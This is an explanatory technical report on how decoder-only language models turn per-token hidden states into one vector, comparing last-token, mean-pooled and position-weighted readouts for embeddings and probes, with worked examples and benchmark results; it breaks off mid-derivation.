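# Last-token and mean-pooled readouts in decoder-only language models

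## What is a readout of a language model's hidden states?

Last-token and mean-pooled readouts are the two most common ways to get a single vector for a whole text from a language model. The model computes a vector for each word or word-piece. The last-token readout keeps only the final vector, and the mean-pooled readout averages all of them. Engineers use the result to search and sort documents, and researchers use it to test whether the model's internal state carries information about properties such as the truth of a statement or the harmfulness of a request.

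### From text to hidden states

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, given the tokens before it. Tokens are words or parts of words. After "so long and thanks for", for example, "all" is a likely next word and "of" an unlikely one (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Common English words mostly take one token each, but a twelve-word German title by Einstein takes 27.

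This report covers decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design behind GPT, Claude and Llama. Each token starts as a fixed vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. According to Jurafsky and Martin, there are usually 12 to 96 layers or more. Each layer updates the vector in two steps. First, an attention step adds a weighted sum of information from the same position and earlier ones, with more weight on the positions most relevant to the current token. Then a small feed-forward network processes each vector separately and adds its output to that vector.

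A hidden state is the vector at one token position after a given layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, index it by position and layer. The same token has a different hidden state after layer 8 than after layer 30. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a 400-token passage produces more than 1.6 million numbers at every layer.

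To predict the next token, the model directly uses only the final-layer state at the last position. It multiplies this state by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. States at earlier positions affect the prediction only through attention. This process doesn't produce a vector meant to represent the whole text, so anyone who wants one has to construct it from the existing states. The readout is the rule for doing so. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "readout function", while most other papers use "pooling".

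### Two uses for one vector

Texts vary in length, but most tools for comparing or classifying things need inputs of a fixed size. A text embedding is a fixed-size vector for a whole text, built so that texts with similar meaning have similar vectors. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists duplicate detection, clustering and document search among the applications of text embeddings. A single vector is convenient for search because the operator can run every document through the model once and store the vectors. When a query arrives, only the query needs a new pass through the model, as Muennighoff (2022) points out in *SGPT*.

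The comparison itself is usually cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. An embedding is thus informative only in relation to other embeddings. Because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, averaging a text's hidden states gives the same result as adding them.

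A probe uses the vector differently. It is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on hidden states while the language model stays fixed. The researcher starts from a question about each text, for instance whether a film review is favourable, and a set of examples with known answers. A linear probe then computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the vector from the readout, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. In the example from Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, part of a course on interpreting neural networks, h is a state of 768 numbers from layer 8, the text is "This movie was terrible", and the probe's output is "negative". Training sets w and b so that the two classes of examples fall on different sides of a threshold. A simpler method, which Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, also uses, takes the average vector of the positive examples, subtracts the average vector of the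 negative ones and treats the difference as the direction of the concept.

A probe takes the readout of one text at a time and can put weights near zero on everything irrelevant to the property it predicts. Cosine similarity, which compares the readouts of two texts, has no such filter, so large components unrelated to meaning can swamp the ones that carry it. A readout may therefore work well for a probe and still make a poor embedding. The two uses overlap when people feed finished embeddings to classifiers. According to the Bau Lab's course material, a probe's success proves that the information can be extracted, but not that the model relies on it.

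### The three formulas

Take the sentence "The film was not good", and suppose that it splits into five tokens, one per word. Call the hidden states at some chosen layer h₁ to h₅, or h₁ to hₙ for a text of n tokens. The readouts of most interest are all weighted sums of these states, a form that Zhang and colleagues write in general as

v = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

They differ only in the weights α:

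- Last-token readout: v = hₙ, so the final weight is 1 and all others are 0.
- Mean-pooled readout: v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n, so every weight is 1/n.
- Position-weighted mean: αᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + n), so weights rise steadily towards the end.

Muennighoff proposed the position-weighted mean for decoder models as a way of favouring the later tokens, which draw on more of the text. For the example sentence the weights are these:

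| | The | film | was | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Position-weighted mean | 1/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 | 4/15 | 5/15 |

Suppose one coordinate of the hidden states tracks how favourable or unfavourable the text has been so far, with invented values 0, 1, 1, −4 and −3. The first three states cannot reflect the word "not", because the causal mask lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The last-token readout gives −3, the mean gives −1 and the position-weighted mean gives about −1.7. The last token does best here largely because the verdict happens to come at the end of the sentence.

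In a long text, the position-weighted mean is fairly close to the plain mean. The final token gets a weight of 2/(n + 1), which is always less than twice its weight of 1/n in the plain mean. With 400 tokens, that is about 0.5%. The difference is clearer over longer stretches, since the second half of such a text receives roughly three quarters of the total weight.

The formulas don't specify which layer to read or which token positions to use. Embedding models mostly use the final layer, while people who train probes often try several. For the last-token readout, many embedding models append an end-of-sequence token, a special marker with no content of its own, and take the state there, as Tang and Yang (2024) do in *Pooling and Attention*. For the mean, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, allow any chosen set of positions, so two papers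 can both report results for "mean pooling" but average over different parts of the text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) averages over only the answer's tokens when the task is to judge whether an answer is true, but over the whole review when the task is to judge sentiment.

Other readouts include max pooling and attention pooling. Max pooling, one of the options in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), takes the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens. This keeps a signal that appears in only a few tokens, but it also keeps outliers. Attention pooling learns the weights α from data.

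A readout can also end in a score instead of a vector. Under the heading of mean pooling, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that scores every token and then averages the scores. For a fixed linear probe this comes to the same thing as averaging the states first:

(1/n) Σ (w · hᵢ + b) = w · ((1/n) Σ hᵢ) + b

The equality fails if the probe converts each score to a probability before averaging, or takes the highest score instead of the average. It also holds only when w is the same in both cases, and a probe trained on single-token states will generally learn a different w from one trained on averages.

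### Measures and training

The usual measure for a probe is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Agarwal writes it as

AUROC = P( f(v⁺) > f(v⁻) )

with f for the probe and v⁺ and v⁻ for the readout vectors of a positive and a negative text. Say two favourable reviews score 0.9 and 0.4 and two unfavourable ones 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs, three are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The measure needs no decision about where to put the threshold, which is convenient for research. It also means that a high AUROC does not guarantee few false alarms at the threshold someone ends up using.

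The standard test for embeddings is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Springer and colleagues describe its English part as 56 datasets covering classification, clustering, pair classification, reranking, retrieval, sentence similarity and summarisation. A multilingual extension covers more than 500 tasks. Papers tend to report one average over the datasets, which can hide that a readout is good at clustering but poor at retrieval. Some papers run only a subset to save computation, so averages from different sources are not always comparable.

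A model is used zero-shot when it has not been trained for the task. For embeddings, this means running texts through an ordinary language model, applying a readout and comparing the results. Jurafsky and Martin use the term more narrowly, for prompts that contain instructions but no labelled examples.

The alternative is contrastive fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights so as to pull the vectors of matching texts together and push others apart. Each training step takes a text x, such as a search query, a matching text y⁺ and several non-matching texts y₁⁻, y₂⁻ and so on. The standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

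loss = −log [ e^(s(x, y⁺)/τ) / ( e^(s(x, y⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(s(x, yᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here s is normally the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and τ, the temperature, is a small number that controls how much weight the loss gives to non-matching texts that are almost as similar to the query as the matching one. If τ = 1/20, the matching text has similarity 0.8 and the only non-matching text has similarity 0.7, the fraction in the square brackets is about 0.88. Raising the first similarity or lowering the second moves the fraction towards 1 and the loss towards 0. The non-matching texts are often the texts paired with other queries in the same batch, so they don't have to be collected separately.

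The similarities in this loss are between embeddings that a readout produces. Anyone fine-tuning a model must therefore choose the readout first, and training then adjusts the weights to work with that readout.

### Why the choice is a puzzle

Only the last token's position has access to the entire input, and averaging mixes its state with many others that had access to less. This is a reason to expect the last token to give the better readout. Its state can hold a summary of the whole text, but next-token prediction rewards only information that helps predict the tokens that follow. Tang and Yang therefore go too far when they reason from this training objective that the last token captures all the information in the sequence. Agarwal contrasts decoder models with BERT, an older kind of model that processes text in both directions and has a special token whose state its developers meant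 for classifying whole passages. Ordinary decoder models have no such token.

Experiments partly support this doubt. Springer and colleagues found that, in zero-shot use on MTEB tasks, the mean scored more than 13 points higher than the last token for the same model, but after contrastive fine-tuning the last token led by about one point. The better readout also depends on the training method. *Text2Token* (2025) reports better results for its own method with the last token, but finds the mean more suitable for LLM2Vec, a rival method. In probing, the best readout varies with the task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* found that the last token best detected environmental content, while max pooling best detected social and governance content. We still need to explain why full access to the input helps so little in an untrained embedding, and how training and the choice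 of task change that.

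## Why can only the final position see the whole input?

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention is the only step through which one token can affect another token's state. The causal mask restricts attention, so hidden states at different positions draw on different amounts of the text. This restriction also affects any average of those states.

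### The mask inside the attention formula

In each layer the model multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices. This gives three vectors per position: a query q, a key k and a value v. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j, divided by √d, is a score for how relevant position j is to position i. Here d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output at position i is the weighted sum of the values:

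oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d), with the sum over m = 1, …, i

The causal mask makes both sums stop at i. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, implements the mask by computing all the scores and setting those for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so later positions get a weight of exactly 0.

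Suppose that the attention scores from position 3 to the tokens of a four-token text are 1, 0, 2 and 3. With the mask, the first three tokens get weights of about 24%, 9% and 67%. Without it, the fourth token would get 64%. The mask has to be applied before the softmax. If the fourth weight were set to 0 afterwards, the fourth score would already have shrunk the other three weights, so position 3 would still depend on a token that it should not depend on.

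### Why more layers don't get around the mask

After any number of layers, the state at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i. This can be proved by induction over the layers. Even a deep model therefore cannot pass information backwards in stages, with token 4 affecting some state in one layer and that state affecting position 2 in the next.

The state at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i. This is true before the first layer, where the state is the fixed vector for token i, plus a vector for the position number in some models. If it is true at every position after some layer, it is also true after the next. In that next layer, the query comes from the state at position i, and the keys and values come from the states at positions 1 to i. None of these states depends on anything after token i, so the attention output doesn't either. The model then adds the old state at position i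 to this output (the residual connection) and runs the feed-forward network on position i alone, so neither operation brings in another position. The claim therefore holds after every layer.

Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *ENTP*, write the result as an equation, with D for the decoder and the outer subscript for the position of the output:

D(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ)ᵢ = D(x₁, …, xᵢ)ᵢ

In an input of n tokens, the state at position i depends only on tokens 1 through i, so changing or deleting later tokens leaves it unchanged. Tokens 1 through i make up the whole input only when i = n.

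Position 1 is the extreme case because it attends only to itself. Its state at every layer is therefore a fixed function of the first token, as Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) observe in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*. The Llama models in their study automatically put the same start-of-sequence token there, so the first state is the same for every text, and a mean over all positions includes that constant state.

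An early state can contain a prediction of later tokens, based on what usually follows, but it does not depend on the tokens that actually follow. After "so long and thanks for", the state at "for" may strongly favour "all" as the next word, and that state stays the same if the writer continues with "nothing" instead.

The final position can attend to every earlier position, but the state at each of those positions depends only on the text up to that point. In "The film was not good", the final position can use the state at "film", which the model computed without "not". This makes no difference in a one-layer model, because attention reads only the raw token vectors, and Ewer and colleagues prove that such a model gives the same last state with or without the causal mask. With two or more layers, the last states can differ.

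### Why next-token training needs the mask

In training, the complete text is available from the start. The model has to predict token 2 from the state at position 1, token 3 from the state at position 2, and so on, so a 1,000-token passage provides 999 predictions in a single pass. Without the mask, position 1 could attend to token 2 and copy it. This would lower the training loss, but copying is useless when the model generates text, because the next token doesn't exist yet. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also notes that the future is known in the training data but not in actual use.

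Next-token prediction requires only that the prediction at position i not use later tokens. Ewer and colleagues trained models that meet this requirement without a mask. For each prediction, their model takes only the tokens so far, lets all of them attend to each other and computes every state from scratch. The total computation for a text therefore grows with the cube of its length, rather than with the square as in an ordinary decoder. For 1,000 tokens, that is about 334 million query–key pairs per layer instead of about 500,000. In small experiments, the unmasked models did better at addition and language modelling. The main argument for the mask is therefore that it saves computation, because the model can compute one set of states and use it for all the predictions.

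The same property saves computation when a model generates text. New tokens cannot change the states of old ones, so a program can store the old tokens' keys and values and compute only those of the new tokens. It can also reuse the stored ones for another request that begins with the same tokens. *SARP* (2026) cites a measurement of a set of traces from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, in which 95.7% of the input tokens already had their keys and values stored.

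A program can reuse stored keys and values only for the part of a request that matches an earlier one from the first token onwards. *Fairway* (2026) gives the example of a request made up of a system prompt S, three documents A, B and C, and a question. If the next request contains S, A, B and a new document D, in that order, the program can reuse its work on S, A and B. If the order is S, D, A, B, it can reuse only S, because it computed the keys and values for A and B without D in front, and they would now be different.

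### What happens to the average of two similar texts

Take two texts of n tokens that share their first k tokens. Their states at positions 1 to k are identical at every layer, so these terms cancel when one subtracts one mean from the other:

v − v′ = (1/n) [ (hₖ₊₁ − h′ₖ₊₁) + … + (hₙ − h′ₙ) ]

If two n-token inputs share their first k tokens, only the last n − k of the n states in the mean can differ. "The film was not good" and "The film was not bad" have the same first four states, so the difference between their means is one fifth of the difference between their last states. If two 400-token reports differ only in their final 20 tokens, where one recommends a treatment and the other rejects it, at most 5% of the states differ. In the position-weighted mean, those 20 states have a combined weight of just under 10%.

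The last-token readout compares hₙ with h′ₙ without this dilution, but the two states may still be very similar.

The dilution is a bigger problem for cosine similarity than for a probe, which can learn to give a large weight to a coordinate that varies little. If two means share 95% of their terms, their cosine similarity will usually be close to 1 even when the texts reach opposite conclusions.

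The effect also depends on where in the text the difference lies. Consider these two pairs, counting each word and the comma as one token:

- "It is false that the bridge is safe" and "It is true that the bridge is safe"
- "The bridge is safe, which is false" and "The bridge is safe, which is true"

All four sentences have eight tokens, and the two sentences in each pair differ in the same word. In the pair that begins with "It is", that word is at position 3, so six of the eight states can differ. In the other pair it is at position 8, so only the last state can differ. The mean may separate the early-verdict pair well and the late-verdict pair poorly, although the two pairs mean the same thing.

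### A four-token example

Call the starting vectors of four tokens a, b, c and d. Suppose that the model has one attention layer and that each position gives equal weight to itself and all earlier positions. Suppose also that the values are simply the starting vectors, and that there is no residual connection or feed-forward network. The states after this layer are

h₁ = a
h₂ = (a + b)/2
h₃ = (a + b + c)/3
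h₄ = (a + b + c + d)/4

Each token has a weight of 25% in the last state. The mean of the four states gives earlier tokens more weight, because a occurs in all four states and d only in the last. The weight of a in the mean is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or about 52%, while the weight of d is (1/4)/4, or about 6%.

The position-weighted mean gives the states weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The state at position i is itself an average over i tokens, so these weights cancel the division by i, and each state adds 10% to the weight of every token in it. Token a is in four states and gets 40%, b gets 30%, c gets 20% and d gets 10%. In this example, early tokens still get more weight than late ones even though late states are weighted more heavily, but the difference is smaller than with the plain mean.

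If we add a second layer of the same kind, its last position takes an equal average of h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, which is the mean-pooled readout of the first layer. The last-token readout after two layers therefore gives the four tokens, in order, weights of 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%.

| Readout | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, last token | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| One layer, mean | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
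| One layer, position-weighted mean | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Two layers, last token | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, mean | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Two layers, position-weighted mean | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% |

A last token can thus compute an average by itself if attention in the final layer spreads its weight evenly, so the two readouts are less opposed than their formulas suggest. Mean pooling fixes in advance how the states are combined, while the last-token readout leaves the combination of earlier states to the model's attention.

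*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives an exact formula for this kind of model at any length and depth. The tilt toward early tokens is much stronger in long texts. With 400 tokens and one layer, the first half has about 85% of the weight in the mean, and the first token has over 2,600 times the weight of the last. In the position-weighted mean, the first half has about 75%.

### Where the position-weighted mean comes from

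Muennighoff introduced the position-weighted mean in 2022 while adapting GPT-type models for search. Search systems at the time relied on BERT-type models, and earlier work on sentence embeddings had found that the mean worked better for BERT than max pooling or the special classification token. Muennighoff argued that this finding does not carry over directly to decoders because of the causal mask, and therefore gave later states more weight in the average. OpenAI's cpt-text, a GPT-type embedding model from about the same time, used the last token instead.

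The position-weighted mean scored only slightly higher than the plain mean. On USEB, a set of sentence-embedding tests, a GPT model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 40.8 with the position-weighted mean and 40.7 with the plain mean before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the scores were 54.2 and 53.0. Muennighoff also tested a smaller model that learned the weights of the average. It scored 51.0, compared with 51.1 for the fixed position weights and 50.8 for the plain mean, so the exact form of the weights seems to matter little.

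The method later spread beyond search. In *WPN*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it to train models away from harmful answers, with a contrastive loss that moves the model's responses towards harmless texts and away from harmful ones. They reject the last-token readout, wrongly arguing that it "discards the preceding tokens". The readout discards the preceding states, but the tokens have already contributed to the last state through attention, as the four-token example shows. A better objection would be that attention may not have carried over enough of their content.

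### What the example leaves out

Real models have residual connections, which add each position's old state to its attention output. This gives every token extra weight in its own state. If each layer in the example takes half of its output from the old state and half from attention, the last state after two layers has weights of about 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%. The last token now has the most weight, followed by the first. The mean of the states at the same layer has weights of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, so it still gives the most weight to the earliest tokens.

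The equal attention weights are also a simplification, though they are roughly what an untrained model produces. Chowdhury notes that the queries and keys in such a model are random and unrelated, so the scores are all near zero and the softmax spreads its weight almost evenly. A trained model can put nearly all the weight on one informative token, wherever it is, and the weights can differ for each text. Many models also encode positions in a way that weakens attention over longer distances, which counteracts the advantage of early tokens.

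Wu and colleagues show that learned attention alone does not remove the tilt. They prove that in a model with attention but no residual connections, the first token's share of every state approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, if the learned weights stay within bounds. This happens because early tokens reach later positions both directly and through all the positions in between, and each layer adds more of these indirect routes. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens only slows this down.

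The theorem cannot fully describe real models, because their states don't end up containing only the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds residual connections that adapt to each layer. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, its predictions of each token's influence were about 85% closer to the measured values than those of an attention-only theory. The percentages in the table are therefore no guide to the weights in an actual model. A readout still puts weights on states, and how much each token counts then depends on what those states contain.

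The example also leaves out feed-forward layers, so every state is a blend of token vectors, and the model can represent "not good" only as some "not" plus some "good". Feed-forward networks are nonlinear, so they can turn that combination into a new feature, such as an unfavourable verdict. A token that receives little attention can then have a large effect on the result.

### Access to a token is not the same as encoding it

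Every token can affect the last position's state, but the tokens, or the meaning of the text, may not be recoverable from that state. In the one-layer example, the last state is (a + b + c + d)/4, which is the same for all 24 orders of the four tokens. If the tokens include "dog", "bites" and "man", a reader can't tell from this vector who bit whom. The mean-pooled readout weights the tokens unequally, so it does change with their order, even though most of the states it averages had access to less of the text.

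Real models encode positions and don't have this blind spot. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove, assuming exact arithmetic, that two different prompts almost never give exactly the same last state. Here, "almost never" means that if the model's initial weights are random draws from a continuous distribution, the probability of such a collision is zero, and ordinary training keeps it at zero. The researchers also compared billions of pairs of prompts on six language models and found no collisions.

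In principle, then, the last state identifies the entire prompt, but the recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the states at all positions. It tries every token in the vocabulary at position 1 until one reproduces the observed state, fixes that token and moves on to position 2. This works because the causal mask ensures that the state at each position depends on only one token that the algorithm has not yet found. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also use all the states, with a different search method, and fully recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts from GPT-2. Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient method that uses only the final state.

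A difference between two last-token states is also of little use if it is tiny. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a long sequence with the same sequence with its last token repeated, and proves that their last states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that the influence of the positional encoding fades with distance. This is compatible with the result of Nikolaou and colleagues, since a distance can shrink towards zero without reaching it. But computers store these numbers with limited precision, so below a certain distance the two states round to the same vector. The paper connects this to over-squashing, the loss of detail when information from many tokens has to pass into one vector of fixed size. A small difference is hard for embeddings and probes to use well before rounding removes it, because it barely changes cosine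 similarity and a linear probe can use it only if it stands out from the variation between other texts.

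## What does each readout lose when the model is used as it is?

In an ordinary language model with no further training, the mean does badly on texts that begin alike and differ later, while the last token does badly on texts whose final words have little to do with the rest. Springer and colleagues tested each weakness separately. On standard benchmarks, the last token's weakness lowers scores far more.

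### Texts that begin alike

Their example is a query, "She loves summer but dislikes the heat", with two candidate matches. "Summer is her favorite but not the temp" means nearly the same as the query. "She loves summer for the warm evenings" has a different meaning but the same first three words as the query. Those words have identical states in both sentences, so the mean counts them as perfect agreement.

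Springer and colleagues had GPT-4 write many triples of this kind, in two designs. In the table, A and B are the two halves of the query. A plus sign marks a half with the same meaning, and a minus sign marks one with a different meaning.

| Difference comes | Query | Right match | Wrong match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | A, B | A⁺, B⁺ | A⁺, B⁻ |
| Early | A, B | A⁺, B⁺ | A⁻, B⁺ |

They ran the sentences through Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and counted how often the right match had the higher cosine similarity to the query. As with the sentences about the bridge, the mean did well when the difference came early and poorly when it came late, because a late difference leaves the early states unchanged.

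The instructions to GPT-4 made the late-difference test harder for the mean. GPT-4 had to write a wrong match that repeats the first half of the query word for word, and a right match with slightly different wording throughout. The wrong match therefore has exactly the same early states as the query, while the right match only has similar ones. This biases the mean towards the wrong match, and the second half has to outweigh that bias.

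Few real sentence pairs are built like this, so Springer and colleagues also looked at existing datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They compared the 10% of pairs with the most similar first halves to the 10% with the most similar second halves. Mean pooling overestimated similarity more in the first group. One pair with a similar beginning was "The best thing you can do is to know your stuff" and "The best thing to do is to overcome the fussiness", which people had rated 0 out of 5. Two datasets, BIOSSES and STS22, did not show the pattern, and BIOSSES is very small.

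### An irrelevant final token

The last-token readout did well on the late-difference triples, since the last token's state has access to the half where the sentences differ. But it failed when Springer and colleagues added one random vocabulary token to the end of every sentence.

Each sentence in a triple ends with its own random token, and the last-token readout takes the state at that token. The comparison then depends heavily on whether the random tokens resemble each other. With mean pooling, a random token added to a 20-token sentence would have a weight of less than 5%, and the causal mask prevents it from changing the other tokens' states.

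Springer and colleagues acknowledge that the added token is artificial, but real documents often end with a page number, a signature or a sentence cut off at a length limit. *Causal2Vec* (2025), which presents a method for training embedding models, describes the same recency bias in long texts, where the state at the end-of-sequence token depends heavily on the tokens just before it.

### Scores on real tasks

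On a subset of MTEB, with Mistral-7B and plain input, the mean averaged 45.88 and the last token 32.52. The gap varies greatly between types of task:

| Task | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 58.21 | 58.23 |
| Pair classification | 73.87 | 46.64 |
| Reranking | 54.44 | 46.51 |
| Sentence similarity | 56.97 | 33.97 |
| Clustering | 23.85 | 13.51 |
| Retrieval | 20.35 | 2.60 |

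The two readouts tie in classification, where MTEB trains a small classifier on the embeddings, much like a probe. The other tasks compare embeddings directly by their similarity or distance. The last state apparently contains about as much information about the classes as the mean does, but it does worse in direct comparisons because other components of the vector dominate them. A classifier can learn to ignore those components.

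Ding and colleagues found even larger gaps in retrieval. They tested three models on seven datasets and scored them by NDCG@10, which is 100 when the top ten results are the best possible ones in the best order. Each cell below gives the mean-pooled score, then the last-token score.

| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 45.66 / 10.66 | 42.70 / 11.89 | 34.11 / 8.80 |
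| SciFact | 42.10 / 0.35 | 49.13 / 17.55 | 27.16 / 0.01 |
| TREC-COVID | 26.02 / 1.96 | 10.69 / 3.59 | 11.16 / 0.92 |
| NFCorpus | 9.03 / 2.64 | 12.97 / 5.63 | 3.90 / 1.74 |
| HotpotQA | 8.80 / 0.21 | 13.36 / 0.11 | 3.04 / 0.02 |
| FiQA2018 | 8.02 / 0.98 | 6.27 / 0.52 | 3.26 / 0.20 |
| SCIDOCS | 2.80 / 0.27 | 3.80 / 0.70 | 4.25 / 0.13 |

Mean pooling scores higher than the last token in all 21 comparisons, but most of its scores are also poor. For comparison, NV-Embed-v2, which was trained for embeddings, scores 62.63 on FiQA2018, a set of financial questions. One reason for the last token's near-zero scores may be that a short query and a long document rarely end in similar ways. The last token does better on ArguAna, where the query is itself a full argument, than on most of the other datasets.

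Ding and colleagues also tested the effect of length on a sentence-similarity task, making longer inputs by joining sentences from pairs with similar human ratings. As the inputs grew, the last token's performance fell sharply, while the mean's stayed fairly stable. Recency bias alone doesn't obviously explain this fall, because the joined pairs have similar ratings, so a readout that reflected only the final pair should still be roughly right.

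The mean also remains useful on much longer documents. On four retrieval tasks with long texts, such as meeting transcripts and screenplays, Ding and colleagues compared input limits of 512 and 8,192 tokens. The plain mean scored higher with the longer limit on every task, for both Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B. Mistral-7B's score on the screenplay task rose from 36.81 to 53.88. Averaging over thousands of states evidently doesn't remove what distinguishes one document from another, at least when the documents differ in topic.

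### A state that predicts the next token

Training does little to make the last state summarise the text. *ReverseEOL* (2026), which proposes a way to improve embeddings without training, describes the state as biased towards predicting the next token rather than capturing the meaning of the input. "She sold the farm and moved to" and "The stolen painting turned up in" differ in meaning, but the same place name could follow either. Texts with the same meaning can also have different likely next words if one stops mid-sentence and the other at a full stop.

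A transformer also does not have to pack everything into its latest state, because later positions can attend to earlier ones. A recurrent network, an older design, reads a text token by token and carries everything forward in one vector, so any detail dropped from that vector is lost. A transformer can use attention to retrieve a name from 300 tokens earlier when the name becomes relevant.

Most embeddings use the output of the final layer, which serves only to predict the next token because nothing in the model attends to it. States in lower layers also supply keys and values to later positions, so training can lead them to hold information that becomes useful only later.

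This suggests a reason for the mean's lead. The model gets its raw scores for the next token by multiplying the final state by the vocabulary matrix W, and this operation is linear:

W · (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n = (W · h₁ + … + W · hₙ)/n

The mean-pooled vector thus corresponds to the average of the model's predictions across all positions, if one uses the states after the last normalisation step. Since the model usually predicts well, this average should favour words that occur in the text or would fit there. The last state corresponds only to a prediction of the word that follows the text. The average is a crude description of the document's topic, but it is more useful for search than that single prediction. This explanation fits the scores, although none of the experiments above tests it directly.

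### Which tokens influence the last state

Researchers measure an input token's influence by how much the final state hₙ changes when the token's starting vector xᵢ changes slightly. This sensitivity, written ‖∂hₙ/∂xᵢ‖, tends to follow a U-shape in decoder-only models, high for the first and last tokens and low in between.

Chowdhury found this shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, using inputs of 2,048 tokens. The shape was practically the same with and without positional encoding. As in the four-token example, the mask gives more weight to the first tokens, and residual connections produce the peak at the end. The strength of this peak depends on how much each layer mixes. If each layer takes a share α of its output from attention and the rest from the old state, the residual connections alone preserve (1 − α)²⁴ of the last token's vector after 24 layers. That is about 8% for α =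 0.1 and almost nothing for α = 0.5.

Chowdhury compared the untrained and trained versions of the model on 200 sequences and found the same overall U-shape in both. The trained model's curve also had sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents, which suggests that the model had learned to detect breaks in content. Chowdhury cautions that sensitivity does not directly measure whether the model can retrieve a fact from a given position.

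Researchers disagree somewhat about what causes recency bias, but their explanations are compatible. Barbero and colleagues attribute it to training, since recent tokens usually matter most for predicting the next one. Chowdhury shows that part of the bias exists before training, but in the untrained model the peak covers only the last token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* adds that some positional encodings make attention favour nearby tokens, and that this effect accumulates over the layers. The architecture favours the final token, and positional encoding and training can extend the advantage to the tokens before it.

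Adding the same end-of-sequence token to every text gives all the embeddings a shared component, because the residual connections preserve that token's vector. This raises the embeddings' cosine similarities without adding any information.

### Over-squashing and collapse

Over-squashing would affect even a model without recency bias, since a long text still has to fit into one vector. The term comes from work on graph neural networks, which pass messages between the nodes of a graph. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) explains that if every node has k neighbours, a node receives information from about k² nodes after two layers and k³ after three, but its vector stays the same size.

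Barbero and colleagues applied this idea to decoder-only models. They prove an upper limit on how sensitive the last state is to each token. The limit is a sum over all the routes by which information from the token can reach the final position. Each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it, with an extra term wherever information stays in place through a residual connection. In a model with five tokens and three layers, there are 15 routes from the first token to the last position, 10 from the second, then 6, 3 and 1. The last token has only one because there is no later position for its information to move to. Earlier tokens have more routes, but a route adds little to the limit if the weights along it are small.

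As an extreme case, they tested repetitive input by asking Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, to name the last digit of a long row of ones that ended in a zero. At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one". It did better when ones and zeros alternated, and when the prompt included a hint to check carefully.

In Gemma 7B, a sequence of around 50 ones and the same sequence with one more 1 had last-token states that were almost indistinguishable at the precision the computer uses. With varied digits, the states also moved closer together as the sequences grew, but more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

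The mean does not escape this collapse. Let v be the mean of n states, and let the new token at the end have the state hₙ₊₁. The causal mask leaves the old states unchanged, so the new mean v′ differs from v by

v′ − v = (hₙ₊₁ − v)/(n + 1)

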